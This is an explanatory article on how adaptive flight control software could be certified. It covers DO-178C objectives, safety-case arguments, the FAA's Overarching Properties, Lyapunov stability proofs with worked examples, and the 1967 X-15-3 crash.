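The 2016 study by Wilkinson and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to find out which objectives cause trouble. NASA's Langley Research Center first surveyed the technology, and the aerospace company Honeywell then worked through DO-178B and DO-178C. Adaptive systems were too varied for a general answer, so the Honeywell team chose one example, an onboard flight controller that learns by comparing the aircraft's response with an expected one. The controller applies its new settings only after a trigger, such as a pilot's command or a component failure. The team left out programs that rewrite themselves or evolve by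 random mutation, because these appeared extremely difficult to model. It also assumed that the learned parameters would stay within predetermined ranges that guarantee stability.

For each objective, the team asked what the objective was for, why it would be harder to meet with the example controller, and what else might provide the evidence. The team's answers partly agree with Jacklin's.

| Work required | Jacklin | Wilkinson and colleagues |
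|---|---|---|
| Writing the requirements | Harder | Harder |
| Writing the test cases | Harder | Harder |
| Tracing requirements to code | No harder | Harder |
| Qualifying software tools | No harder | Harder for some tools |
| Following agreed coding standards | No harder | Perhaps no harder |
| Producing the executable code | No harder | No harder |

Jacklin disagrees with Wilkinson and colleagues about tracing, possibly because they mean different things by it. Jacklin is writing about a document, which a developer can produce for any program. Wilkinson and colleagues ask whether the trace shows that the code does everything it should and nothing else. This is difficult to show when no particular line of code corresponds to a behaviour that the controller learned. They also found it harder to establish the software's maximum time and memory use, since this may vary with what the controller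 has learned. They ran short of resources and did not finish the analysis, so some of their "no harder" verdicts are tentative.

The study's main conclusion is that software assurance alone cannot ensure the safe use of adaptive systems. Much of the work has to happen earlier, when engineers design the system as a whole, and the study proposes five safety objectives for that stage:

1. The learning algorithm is stable and converges, meaning that its parameters settle on suitable values. Developers establish this before the aircraft enters service, for example with a stability proof.
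2. It remains stable and convergent in flight, with runtime monitors to detect when it does not.
3. It controls the aircraft only when appropriate.
4. Switching it on or off does not jolt the aircraft dangerously, which may require fading one controller out as the other takes over.
5. It does not learn from noise, or drift away from a good solution when the aircraft's movements provide no useful information. A simple precaution is to ignore very small signals.

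Wilkinson and colleagues recommend starting with a safety case, deriving the requirements from it, and only then applying DO-178C, relying more on mathematical analysis and less on testing. They thought this could fit within the existing regulations. But the plan also needs a way to divide the learned states into a manageable number of classes, and a measure of how many of those states the verification has covered. They wrote in 2016 that these techniques were "not known".

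The approach also depends heavily on getting the requirements right, and faulty requirements contributed to both the Warsaw accident and the 737 MAX crashes. It further assumes that engineers can set safe ranges for the learned parameters in advance. According to the study, this may be infeasible for a controller that directly reconfigures itself after a drastic change in the aircraft, and such a controller may have no backup. The approach therefore looks much better suited to modest adjustments than to saving a badly damaged aircraft, which is the usual reason for wanting adaptive control.

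### Why there is so little best practice to follow

Best practice in aviation comes largely from experience with earlier systems, but adaptive controllers had no certified predecessors in civil use. Jacklin admits that he therefore can't tell whether his list of gaps is complete.

Some existing practices also work less well for adaptive software. With dissimilar software, for example, engineers compare the results of two programs. Jacklin points out that two adaptive controllers could bring an aircraft to the same final state by different routes, so a disagreement along the way doesn't necessarily mean that either has failed. DO-178B also expects developers to define their tests before they write any code, but designers of adaptive controllers tend to find the right learning speed by trial and error in simulation, because learning too fast can make the aircraft oscillate. According to Jacklin,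 they typically keep no record of what they tried and rejected, so they lose some of the evidence a certification authority would want.

Research flights supply only part of the missing experience. Jacklin notes that research programmes tightly restrict the flight conditions and the kinds of adaptation they test, which helps them demonstrate a concept quickly but leaves others to develop a version that can be certified. Military use is also an imperfect guide. Wilkinson and colleagues report that Boeing uses adaptive control in production Joint Direct Attack Munitions, which are guided bombs. Each bomb flies only once and briefly, so even a good record can't show how a controller would behave if it kept learning for years on a passenger aircraft.

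This creates a circular problem for developers, who need approved systems to build up good practice and good practice to get a system approved. The position had not obviously changed by January 2018, when the NASA talk *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (Nguyen, 2018) still listed certification gaps as a main topic. The talk is too old to show whether any authority has approved an adaptive flight controller by late 2026.

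One way out of the circle might be to begin with functions that the pilot switches on. Jacklin describes an autopilot in Cirrus light aircraft with a button that levels the wings, even from 75 degrees of roll and 50 degrees of pitch. The authorities certified it as part of the autopilot, which counts as a tool for the pilot, rather than as an automatic adaptive controller. He suggests that an adaptive controller might also qualify for a lower safety category if the pilot activates it, and he sees the Cirrus system as a step towards collecting the data that a future safety case would need.

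## What would a safety case for an adaptive controller have to argue?

The safety case would have to argue that the controller saves some damaged aircraft that would otherwise crash, and that it does not endanger healthy ones. In 2007 Alexander and colleagues sketched the main parts of such an argument for uncrewed aircraft, but left them separate because how they fit together depends on the design. This section uses an imaginary survey aircraft to show how a developer might join them. Its controller is meant to keep it flying after it loses part of a wing.

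### Three regions of behaviour

Alexander and colleagues divide an aircraft's behaviour into normal, abnormal but safe, and unsafe. For the survey aircraft, a steady cruise is normal. If one aileron jams, the aircraft flies clumsily but a conventional controller can still fly it back, so its behaviour is abnormal but safe. If it loses the outer third of its left wing, a conventional controller can't stop it rolling over, so its behaviour is unsafe.

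A conventional controller could handle normal flight, so the main reason to use an adaptive one is to make some of the unsafe region survivable. The safety case's core claim is that the aircraft gains this benefit "without any increase in risk".

The risk that an adaptive controller will crash a healthy aircraft is easy to underrate. Suppose severe damage happens once in 100,000 flight hours and the controller saves half of the damaged aircraft. It then prevents one crash every 200,000 hours. If faulty learning also brings down a healthy aircraft once every 100,000 hours, the controller causes two crashes for each one it prevents.

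### Safe compared with what?

The top claim could be that the aircraft is at least as safe with the adaptive controller as with a conventional one. It could instead be that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), a British standard based on weighing the remaining risk against the cost of reducing it.

In normal flight, and after failures that a conventional controller can handle, the adaptive controller must behave like the conventional one, apart from differences too small to affect safe flight. In some of the conditions where the conventional controller would be unsafe, the adaptive controller must keep the aircraft safe. The developer must also show that whatever the adaptive controller does to rescue a damaged aircraft can't add risk when the conventional controller would have coped. This standard is stricter than counting crashes, because a controller that prevented two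 crashes for each one it caused would still fail to meet it.

Staying airborne is not always safer. Nobody is on board the survey aircraft, so the people at risk are on the ground or in other aircraft. A crippled aircraft that flies on towards a town may be more dangerous than one that comes down in a field. The developer would therefore have to define a successful rescue before claiming that the controller achieves it.

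### Showing that it flies well enough

In normal flight, the developer can put the adaptive controller and a conventional one through the same manoeuvres and compare the results. Alexander and colleagues call this a "back to back" check. The check also works with a jammed aileron, because the conventional controller still provides a sensible reference.

The check no longer works once part of the wing is gone, because the conventional controller would lose the aircraft. The developer then has to simulate particular kinds of damage and judge directly whether the aircraft remains controllable. Alexander and colleagues suggest tying the standard for acceptable handling to the severity categories used in certification. A "major" effect might be acceptable in the abnormal but safe region, and a "hazardous" effect might be acceptable where a conventional controller would have lost the aircraft.

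So the evidence is weakest for the conditions that justify using an adaptive controller. Someone has to decide which damage to simulate, and Alexander and colleagues asked NASA whether it had guidance on this. If Rushby is right that useful assumptions about damage are almost impossible to state, the developer can still claim that the controller copes with the simulated cases, but has little basis for claiming that it copes with damage in general.

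### Keeping it within limits

A safety case could argue that the controller's behaviour stays within safe bounds, which would avoid having to predict everything it might learn. If the bounds are built into the controller, the developer has to show that it can't leave them. If a runtime monitor enforces them, the developer has to show that the monitor detects when the aircraft departs from its intended motion and can correct the commands in time.

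Some aircraft already limit how fast a control surface may move, or how long its actuator may run at full speed. Such limits could stop an adaptive controller from compensating for damage. After losing part of a wing, the survey aircraft might need large, rapid and sustained aileron movements that would be alarming on a healthy aircraft. Alexander and colleagues therefore wanted to limit the motion of the whole aircraft instead, or at least to have those limits override the ones on individual actuators. They did not know whether an aircraft can determine enough about its own trajectory to apply such limits, and left that question to NASA.

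They also assume that some damage is too severe for any controller to handle, so the claim has to exclude what they call an "extreme loss of capability". That is reasonable, but the exclusion needs a boundary set in advance. Otherwise the developer could explain away any crash by saying that the damage was too severe.

### Learning before flight or during it

With offline learning, the safety case needs to show only that the frozen controller flies well enough and that the code implements it correctly. But developers can rely on such a controller only for damage reasonably similar to its training scenarios. Alexander and colleagues hypothesize that online learning would do better because it responds to the damage that actually occurs, but they expect it to be harder to assure.

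Learning adds several claims to the safety case, including that it doesn't make the aircraft less safe in regions where a conventional controller copes, and that it doesn't corrupt the software that provides normal control. A back-to-back check on the ground can't establish the first claim by itself, because it compares the conventional controller with the adaptive one only as it was at the time of the check. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that testing and simulation may not be adequate. The second claim is easier to support if the adaptive software runs in a separate partition and can't overwrite the other software.

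The controller should also cope with as much damage as possible. Alexander and colleagues propose measuring where its limit falls between the damage that makes a conventional controller fail and the damage that no controller could handle. Damage has no simple scale, so they expect developers will have to simulate it and argue that the scenarios are credible and challenging.

### Knowing when the aircraft is damaged

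If the adaptive controller acts only after damage, something has to switch it on. Sensors can't usually detect a missing piece of wing directly, but they can detect that the aircraft is yawing too far or approaching a stall. The case would have to argue that the software can detect damage from such signs, switch soon enough for the aircraft to recover, and rarely switch by mistake. Speed is a particular problem for a controller that learns online, because it still has to learn after the switch.

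Mistaken switching matters because a controller designed for aircraft that would otherwise crash could end up operating mostly on healthy ones. If severe damage happens once in 100,000 hours and the detector gives a false alarm once in 1,000 hours, there will be about a hundred false alarms for each genuine one.

Rushby gives an example of a serious false alarm. In May 1997, while the pilots of an American Airlines A300 were recovering from a major upset, fault-detection software rejected a real roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second as implausible. This triggered a reset, and the pilots lost all their instruments. Rushby suggests that a certification authority might relax its concerns about an adaptive controller for an aircraft that is already doomed, but would be extremely concerned about the switch. In his slides on adaptive control, he says that an automatic switch is impossible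 to certify and that pilots would never use a manual one.

The alternative is to let the adaptive controller fly all the time, which removes the need to detect the damage and switch controllers. But the adaptive controller would then also fly every undamaged aircraft, so the developer would have to rely much more on the evidence that it handles normal flight safely.

### The case written out

The table sets out one version of the safety case, for a survey aircraft with online learning, a limit on its commands and an automatic switch. Most of the claims come from Alexander and colleagues, who left much of the evidence for a developer to supply.

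| Claim at the bottom of the case | Evidence that could support it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The developers have identified the important hazards | Records of the hazard analysis, the analysts' competence and independent reviews | Process |
| On a healthy aircraft, it behaves enough like a conventional controller | Back-to-back results from simulation and flight, including after long periods of learning | Product |
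| After failures a conventional controller can handle, it does so too | The same comparison with failures introduced | Product |
| It keeps the aircraft controllable after some damage that would defeat a conventional controller | Results from damage simulations and tests on scale models | Product |
| The damage scenarios are credible and challenging | Data on real damage, and reviews of how engineers chose the scenarios | Both |
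| Its commands keep the aircraft within safe limits, up to an extreme loss of capability | A proof about the controller, or test results for the monitor | Product |
| The switch acts in time and rarely acts by mistake | Simulated damage, and recordings of healthy flights replayed through the detector | Product |
| Learning cannot corrupt the normal control software | Analysis and tests of the partition | Product |
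| The code implements the design | Test results, supported by DO-178C reviews and trace records | Both |

Product evidence has to support most of these claims, but the developer also needs process evidence. For example, no test could show that the hazard list is complete, so confidence in it depends largely on who drew it up and how. Process evidence also supports the test results, as it does for ordinary flight software.

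### What follows if all the evidence is about process

Suppose the developer keeps every claim in the table but replaces all the product evidence with process evidence. For normal flight, the file now shows that the team planned a back-to-back comparison, that qualified engineers ran it on an approved simulator, and that an independent reviewer signed it off, but it doesn't contain the results.

A reader can conclude from this file that the team did the comparison properly, but not that the two controllers behaved alike. A signature confirming that the controllers behaved alike would help, but only as second-hand product evidence, no stronger than the results behind it. The same applies to every other claim about how the aircraft behaves. If all the records are in order, a reader can conclude only that the team followed good practice.

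To get from there to safety, the developer needs one more premise:

1. The team carried out every activity that good practice calls for.
2. Controllers developed with those activities are nearly always safe.
3. Therefore this controller is very probably safe.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which needs a track record to support it. Ordinary flight software has such a record, but an adaptive controller for damaged aircraft does not. The controller's developers could therefore complete every activity on the list and still have little reason to believe the premise.

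Jacklin's doubt is therefore justified for a safety case built entirely on process evidence. It doesn't apply to a case built like the table, because simulation results and proofs concern what the aircraft does. Those results and proofs may still be too weak to support the claims, and more good practice alone won't necessarily fix that.

### When good practice is part of the claim

The ALARP version of the top claim complicates this contrast. Alexander and colleagues divide it into four claims:

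- the adaptive controller makes some otherwise unsafe situations safe
- the aircraft could not get this benefit without adaptive control
- reducing the risk further would cost more than it was worth
- the remaining risk is tolerable

For simplicity, the third claim leaves out the usual British requirement that the cost be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

To support the third claim, the developer has to show what else the team could have done and why it would not have been worthwhile. Watching the aircraft fly is not enough to settle this. For the survey aircraft, the options might include another motion sensor, a stronger wing or a ban on flying over towns. In Britain, the argument usually starts with recognised good practice. A developer who has left out a precaution that others routinely take will struggle to show that it was not reasonably practicable. Even after taking all the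 routine precautions, the developer must still consider whether more is worth doing.

Under ALARP, following good practice is part of what makes a risk acceptable. Jacklin distinguishes a system whose developers followed every best practice from one that is safe, but British regulators would define safety partly by whether the developers followed good practice. Even so, good practice can't establish that the remaining risk is tolerable, because a team might take every reasonable precaution and still produce an aircraft too dangerous to fly.

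Adaptive control has so little recognised good practice that the developer must also justify adopting or rejecting each precaution by estimating its effect on risk, which again requires product evidence.

The second claim may be the hardest to defend. Rushby argues that building in more fault tolerance is a better way to protect against a failed actuator. If a spare actuator would save the survey aircraft at reasonable cost, the ALARP argument for adaptive control fails in that case, however well the controller performs. The argument is stronger for structural damage, because designers can't fit a spare for every part of a wing.

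### The Overarching Properties

The FAA and NASA have backed a different way of moving the argument from activities to the product. It began with an FAA workshop in December 2015, and a working group of regulators, researchers and companies developed it into three Overarching Properties. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains them on the assumption that a product that truly has all three is fit for approval:

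- **Intent:** the written record of what the product should do is correct and complete with respect to what the people responsible for it need, including what safety and the regulations require.
- **Correctness:** the product does what that record specifies, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the record does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

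For the survey aircraft, Intent would cover how much damage the controller should survive and how gently it should fly a healthy aircraft. Correctness would cover whether it does both. Innocuity would cover anything else it might do, such as learning from sensor noise during a quiet cruise.

The properties are meant to give developers an alternative to DO-178C, which would remain available. There are far fewer properties than the dozens of objectives in DO-178C, and unlike those objectives, they describe what the product must be like. The working group spent much of 2017 and 2018 trying to write criteria for judging whether a product has these properties. Case studies exposed deficiencies in this approach, so the group turned to explicit arguments, which makes the method similar to a safety case.

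But a developer can still fill such an argument with process evidence. Holloway suggests that companies new to the approach could start by proposing to comply with an existing document, such as DO-178C, to ensure that the product has the properties. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, add that a developer may demonstrate a property through a structured development process without showing it directly in the system's behaviour, because experience shows that such processes work. As before, that premise is unsupported for an adaptive controller.

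The properties also leave some of the hardest questions outside the argument. They require a safety assessment but don't cover how engineers carry it out. Developers may assume that the people specifying the product know enough to express what they want, which is a large assumption when the product is supposed to handle damage that nobody can describe in advance. "Foreseeable operating conditions" means all known conditions, normal and abnormal, so a controller could be correct in this sense and still fail after an unfamiliar kind of damage.

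There is also no conclusive proof that the three properties are sufficient. Holloway reports that doubters had been challenged since 2016 to describe a product that has all three but should not fly, and that none had done so by 2019. He considers this suggestive but not proof, and points out that no one has shown the existing standards to be sufficient in the abstract either.

### An industrial trial

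*Overarching Properties as means of compliance*, a 2021 study by Daw, Beecher and colleagues from Raytheon Technologies, Pratt & Whitney and NASA, gives an example of such an argument. It applies the properties to one component of an uncrewed aircraft and proposes existing standards for the rest. The component uses sensor readings to model the aircraft's motion, allowing for wear, faults and weather, and helps the aircraft steer around obstacles. Detailed requirements for every intermediate value inside the model would create a lot of work without making the aircraft safer.

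Engineers had a more accurate model on the ground, but it was too slow and its running time too unpredictable for flight. In the argument for Intent, they calibrate this ground model with data from real aircraft and use it as the standard of accuracy. For Correctness, they run both models on the same inputs across the flight envelope and compare the outputs. If the onboard model differs from the ground model by more than a cautious margin, they must show that the error does not make the aircraft's control unsafe. This is much like the back-to-back check for an adaptive controller, and it too depends on a trustworthy reference.

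This part of the argument rests on four premises: engineers have identified test cases covering the whole envelope, they have collected the output data, they have identified the outputs outside the margin, and the inaccuracy of those outputs does not compromise safety. As worded, the first three describe work that people have done, and only the last describes a property of the aircraft. Daw and colleagues themselves note that writing these arguments requires engineers to switch from thinking about activities to thinking about statements that can be true or false.

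For Innocuity, they first supposed that the component had no unintended behaviour, looked for defeaters, and turned these into premises the developer must support. One premise is that the component uses none of several technologies known to cause unintended behaviour, including machine learning and non-deterministic algorithms. The developer of a controller that learns with a neural network could not use that premise, so the study leaves open how that developer would argue Innocuity.

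Later work has applied the properties directly to machine learning. Daw and Holloway describe a neural network that monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft's backup power supply. Its developers established Innocuity, but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness because they could not show that their data were representative enough. They therefore had stronger grounds for thinking the network would do no harm than for thinking it would do its job. That may be tolerable for a battery monitor, but the survey aircraft's controller has to do its job for the rescue to succeed.

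### A shortage of real cases

Safety engineers normally derive argument patterns from safety cases that have already succeeded. In 2007 there were no safety cases for adaptive flight control, so Alexander and colleagues worked from first principles. They thought it "highly improbable" that all their patterns would last. A developer who used them would be following a careful proposal, with no evidence yet that arguments of this form lead to safe aircraft.

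Others have since extended the method. In *SACS* (2011), Hauge and Stølen proposed linked patterns for safe adaptive control software, covering requirements and design as well as the safety case. In *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in ‘Intelligent’ Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd, Kelly and colleagues considered using behavioural bounds in engine control. These are frameworks for building a case, so they don't supply the missing experience. Companies seldom publish their safety cases in full, so it is hard to know whether any developer has completed one for an adaptive flight controller.

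The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (July 2026) is the most ambitious recent example, though it addresses a related problem. It applies the Overarching Properties to a system that uses machine learning to line an aircraft up with a runway, at Level A, the strictest assurance level. That task is much better defined than flying an aircraft with an unknown part of its wing missing, so even a convincing argument for the runway system would not cover the damage scenarios.

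## Can a mathematical proof show that a learning controller is safe?

A proof can show that a learning controller will eventually bring an aircraft back to its intended motion, if the aircraft fits the proof's assumptions. But the aircraft may stray dangerously far first, and a small effect that the designers left out can make a provably stable controller unstable. Another kind of proof avoids much of this problem by covering every value the controller could learn. It can be good evidence that learning won't harm a healthy aircraft, but it can't show that the controller will learn to save the aircraft after damage.

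### Proving that the aircraft returns

Most stability proofs for adaptive controllers use a method that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892. The designers look for a quantity, a little like energy, that can never increase while the controller is working. A very simple model of an aircraft is enough to show the method:

x′ = ax + u

Here x is the aircraft's deviation from its intended attitude, in degrees, x′ is the rate at which x changes per second, and u is the controller's command. The number a describes how the aircraft behaves without control. If a is positive, any deviation grows by itself. The designers don't know a, so they let the controller learn a gain k:

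u = −kx

k′ = gx²

Under the first equation, the controller pushes the aircraft back in proportion to its deviation. The second is the learning rule, which raises k as long as there is any deviation. The designers choose the learning rate g, a positive number. Putting the command into the model gives x′ = (a − k)x, so the deviation shrinks once k exceeds a.

To prove that the deviation dies away, take any fixed number m greater than a. Nobody has to know its value, because the proof needs only that such a number exists. Then define

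V = x²/2 + (k − m)²/(2g)

and work out how fast V changes:

V′ = x·x′ + (k − m)·k′/g = (a − k)x² + (k − m)x² = −(m − a)x²

Since m is greater than a, V′ is never positive, so V never rises above its starting value. Therefore, neither x nor k can grow without limit. The learning rule never lowers k, so k must level off. Since k rises by g times the running total of x², that total must also level off, and x must go to zero.

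The proof works for every value of a, even though the controller starts out knowing nothing about the aircraft. It does not show that k reaches a correct value. Any k above a would work, and where k ends up depends on the learning rate and the starting point.

The proof also doesn't show that x stays small along the way. Setting m = a in the calculation makes V′ exactly zero, so x² + (k − a)²/g stays constant throughout the flight. Suppose a = 1 and the aircraft starts with x = 1 and k = 0. The constant is then 1 + 1/g, and x peaks when k reaches 1, where x² = 1 + 1/g. With g = 0.01, the deviation climbs to about 10 degrees in three seconds before it falls. If the aircraft breaks up or stalls beyond 5 degrees, it is lost even though the controller is provably stable.

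To keep x within 5, the designers need 1 + 1/g to be at most 25, so g must be at least 1/24. That assumes a = 1. For any positive a, the minimum is a²/24, so an aircraft with a = 3 needs a learning rate nine times as high. The designers could prove that x returns to zero without knowing anything about a, but to keep the aircraft inside its flight envelope they need to know how large a could be.

### Drift under a steady disturbance

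A high learning rate has its own cost. Suppose the aircraft is slightly out of trim, which adds a constant push d:

x′ = (a − k)x + d

The deviation now settles near d/(k − a) instead of zero, and because it never quite reaches zero, the learning rule goes on raising k. Once k is well above a, it rises at a rate of about gd²/(k − a)², which gives

k ≈ a + (3gd²t)^(1/3)

where t is the time in seconds. This does no harm in the simple model, since a higher gain only makes the deviation smaller. But real actuators take time to respond. If the command passes through two lags of 0.1 seconds each, and a is still 1, a standard calculation shows that the loop is stable only for k between 1 and 16.2. With g = 1 and d = 1, k passes 16.2 after about 20 minutes. By then the deviation has shrunk to less than a tenth of a degree, so the aircraft seems to be flying better than ever. It then begins to oscillate,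 and the learning rule responds by raising k further.

| Learning rate g | Peak deviation, no disturbance | Time until unstable, with d = 1 and both lags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 degrees | 33 hours |
| 1/24 | 5 degrees | 8 hours |
| 1 | 1.4 degrees | 20 minutes |

Faster learning keeps the aircraft closer to its intended attitude at first, but brings on the instability sooner. A smaller disturbance delays the instability. If the disturbance were a tenth as large, the time in the last row would be 33 hours, longer than any single test flight is likely to last.

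Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found this weakness in the leading adaptive algorithms soon after others had proved those algorithms stable. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) simulated a simple system with a fast, heavily damped extra response that the controller's design ignored. A command containing a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second (about two and a half cycles per second) made the system unstable, but a slightly larger wave at half that frequency did not.

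Designers can restrict the commands they send, but they can't choose the disturbances. When Rohrs and colleagues held the command constant and added a disturbance at the apparently harmless frequency, the output seemed to settle while one of the gains drifted until the system became unstable. A constant disturbance had the same effect. They found the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining in the output, which matches the d² in the formula above.

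The stability proofs were valid, but they assumed the designers knew how many stages of lag lay between command and response. Every physical system has extra lags at high frequencies and is subject to disturbances. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence in practical designs. They later allowed for such controllers where a known stable backup could take over.

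### Repairs to the learning rule

One repair is a dead zone, which stops learning when the deviation is small. In the example with d = 1, a dead zone of 0.1 degrees stops k at about 11, safely below 16.2. Either halving the dead zone to 0.05 degrees or doubling the disturbance would let k reach 21. The designers therefore have to know how large the disturbance can be.

Parameter projection instead keeps the learned values within limits set in advance. A ceiling of 10 on k would prevent the instability in the example, however long the disturbance lasted. But if the actuators were half as fast, with lags of 0.2 seconds, the loop would be stable only for k up to 6.4, so the ceiling would be too high. Nguyen lists projection among the standard remedies, along with modifications that add damping to the learning. He notes that they make the controller more robust but less accurate in following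 commands, and that stability can still be a problem if the aircraft changes substantially.

These repairs have their own proofs. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a form of projection to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics, which they call a long-standing problem. Their result applies to linear systems whose dynamics don't change over time and whose internal states the controller can measure. The IEEE Control Systems Society's (2021) timeline of the field lists guaranteed robustness margins among the most recent milestones, decades after the first stability proofs.

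In L1 adaptive control, which Chengyu Cao and Naira Hovakimyan introduced in 2006, the controller learns very quickly, but a filter removes rapid changes from its command before they reach the actuators. Hovakimyan's lecture slides describe this as a separation between adaptation and robustness. Designers can raise the learning rate to get a quick response and rely on the filter to protect the parts of the aircraft they haven't modelled. Supporters have flown the method on a small uncrewed aircraft with unmodelled dynamics deliberately added, and the aircraft remained stable.

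Critics dispute how much of this is due to learning. The control theorists Romeo Ortega and Elena Panteley argued in 2014 that an L1 controller always converges to an ordinary linear controller with fixed gains, and performs no better than one. If they are right, L1 control might be easier to certify, because engineers could analyse it with conventional methods. But a certification authority could then reasonably ask why the developer had not submitted the fixed controller instead.

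### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96, which Honeywell designed without a stability proof. The controller kept raising its gains until it detected the beginnings of an oscillation, at around half a cycle per second, and then lowered them. The aircraft therefore always flew close to the highest gain it could tolerate. This worked well for years, and pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the two aircraft with conventional controllers, especially during re-entry.

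The X-15-3 crashed on its 65th flight, on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the flight. A minute after launch, an electric motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The aircraft slowly yawed off course while ground controllers assured Adams that he was in good shape. It entered a spin and came out of it into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at their maximum speed. The aircraft started to break up after another 17 seconds.

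Nguyen cites the crash as an example of how a lack of robustness can undermine stability, but adaptive control was only part of the cause. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing motor set off the accident, and that ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting the mission at the first clear signs of trouble. But they also conclude that the oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near maximum gain, and Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation by switching the system off when he took manual control. The crash was the only aerospace accident as of 2014 in which a crew had died aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014).

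Mathematics might have given better warning of the accident than simulation. NASA analysts explained the oscillation with describing functions, an old pencil-and-paper technique (NASA, 2015). Engineers use it to approximate how a component such as a rate-limited actuator responds to a sine wave, and to predict when an oscillation will sustain itself. Jeb Orr, one of the analysts, thought that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the problem.

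In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky used a computer model of the X-15 and its MH-96 controller to test whether a controller with a stability proof would have saved the aircraft. They represented the electrical fault as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. With the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted off heading, went into a spin and dived, much as the real one had. They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that has a stability proof. It adds learned corrections to a conventional controller, keeps the learned values bounded, and avoids learning from errors that arise only because an actuator has reached its limit. With this controller and the same fault, the simulated aircraft completed the flight.

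The simulation by Dydek and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have been safe with such a controller. The 80 per cent loss of effectiveness was their own assumption, and their controller was designed to handle partial losses of this kind. They chose its ten reference conditions along the planned flight path rather than across the whole flight envelope. The new controller also measured more of the aircraft's motion and had a better conventional controller underneath, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of having a proof. The simulation did not include a pilot with misleading instruments. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) develops the design further, again with a proof that takes account of actuator limits.

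### Jacklin's objections

Jacklin accepts that Lyapunov's method is mathematically sound, but thinks it may never provide the kind of assurance that certification requires. He first objects that a proof depends on a mathematical model of the aircraft in all the flight conditions of interest. If damage changes the aircraft, the proof may no longer apply.

For adaptive controllers, this objection applies when damage changes the form of the model, but not when it changes only the value of a. The proof above holds for any value of a, so if damage suddenly changes a from 1 to 3, the same argument applies from the new conditions and x still returns to zero. But if a broken linkage made the controls work in reverse, for example, the command would push x further from zero, and the learning rule would make the command stronger. The controller that Dydek and colleagues designed for the X-15 also relies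 on knowing which way each control acts. It is hard to guarantee the form of the model for a wing with a piece missing.

Jacklin also objects that these proofs show the controller will succeed eventually, but not how soon. The 10-degree excursion in the example supports his objection. Designers can sometimes calculate a limit on the excursion, but only by making further assumptions about the aircraft. They can't simply speed up the learning, because learning too fast can cause instability.

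The proofs also have no equivalent of gain and phase margins, so they don't show how close a stable controller is to becoming unstable. Nguyen was still making this complaint in 2018, and added that some predictions based on Lyapunov's theory are too conservative to be practical. But designers can keep the adaptive part simple enough for conventional margins to remain useful. For its Space Launch System rocket, NASA combined a fixed-gain controller with an adaptive element that strengthens the response when errors are large and weakens it when unwanted frequencies appear. The design is directly tied to classical stability margins, and NASA tested it in 2013 by flying an F/A-18 through more than 100 simulated rocket trajectories.

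The last objection is that a Lyapunov proof may not convince an FAA official or a designated engineer, since Jacklin writes that most engineers don't easily understand such proofs. But a reviewer can use software to check the algebra and concentrate on the assumptions. In the example, an experienced flight control engineer is well placed to ask about lags and disturbances. A developer could answer much of this objection by listing the assumptions in ordinary engineering terms, with the evidence for each one.

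### Proofs that hold whatever the controller learns

The strongest reply to these objections is Rushby's suggestion to prove that an adaptive controller works for any values of its learned parameters. Learning would then affect performance but not safety. In 2009 he reported that his colleague Ashish Tiwari had techniques for doing this.

The example shows how such a proof can work. Suppose that a is at most 2, that the disturbance is never stronger than 1 in either direction, and that a simple limit in the software keeps k between 3 and 8. Ignore the actuator lags for the moment. If the deviation ever reached 5 degrees, its rate of change would be at most

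(2 − 3) × 5 + 1 = −4

so x would already be falling. The same calculation at −5 shows x rising. An aircraft that starts within 5 degrees of its intended attitude can therefore never leave that range.

This argument does not depend on the learning rule. The controller could learn too slowly, fit noise or contain a programming error, and the aircraft would still stay within 5 degrees as long as the limit on k worked. Learning is still useful because a larger k leaves a smaller deviation. With a = 1 and d = 1, the remaining deviation is half a degree when k is 3 and a seventh of a degree when k is 8. The limit is a few lines of fixed code, which developers can specify, test and trace under DO-178C like any other code.

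This is a simple barrier argument, which uses an aircraft's behavior at the boundary of a safe region to show that it can't leave. Jacklin objects to barrier methods, as to Lyapunov proofs, because they need a model of the aircraft. They also need a mathematical description of the unsafe region. More recent versions include learning in the argument. In 2020, Andrew Taylor and Aaron Ames published a method that keeps a system within its safe region while its estimates are still wrong. The learning rate has to be high enough for the largest possible initial error, much as it had to be at least a²/24 in the first example. Brett Lopez, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Jonathan How then made the approach less cautious by using flight data to narrow the range of possible errors.

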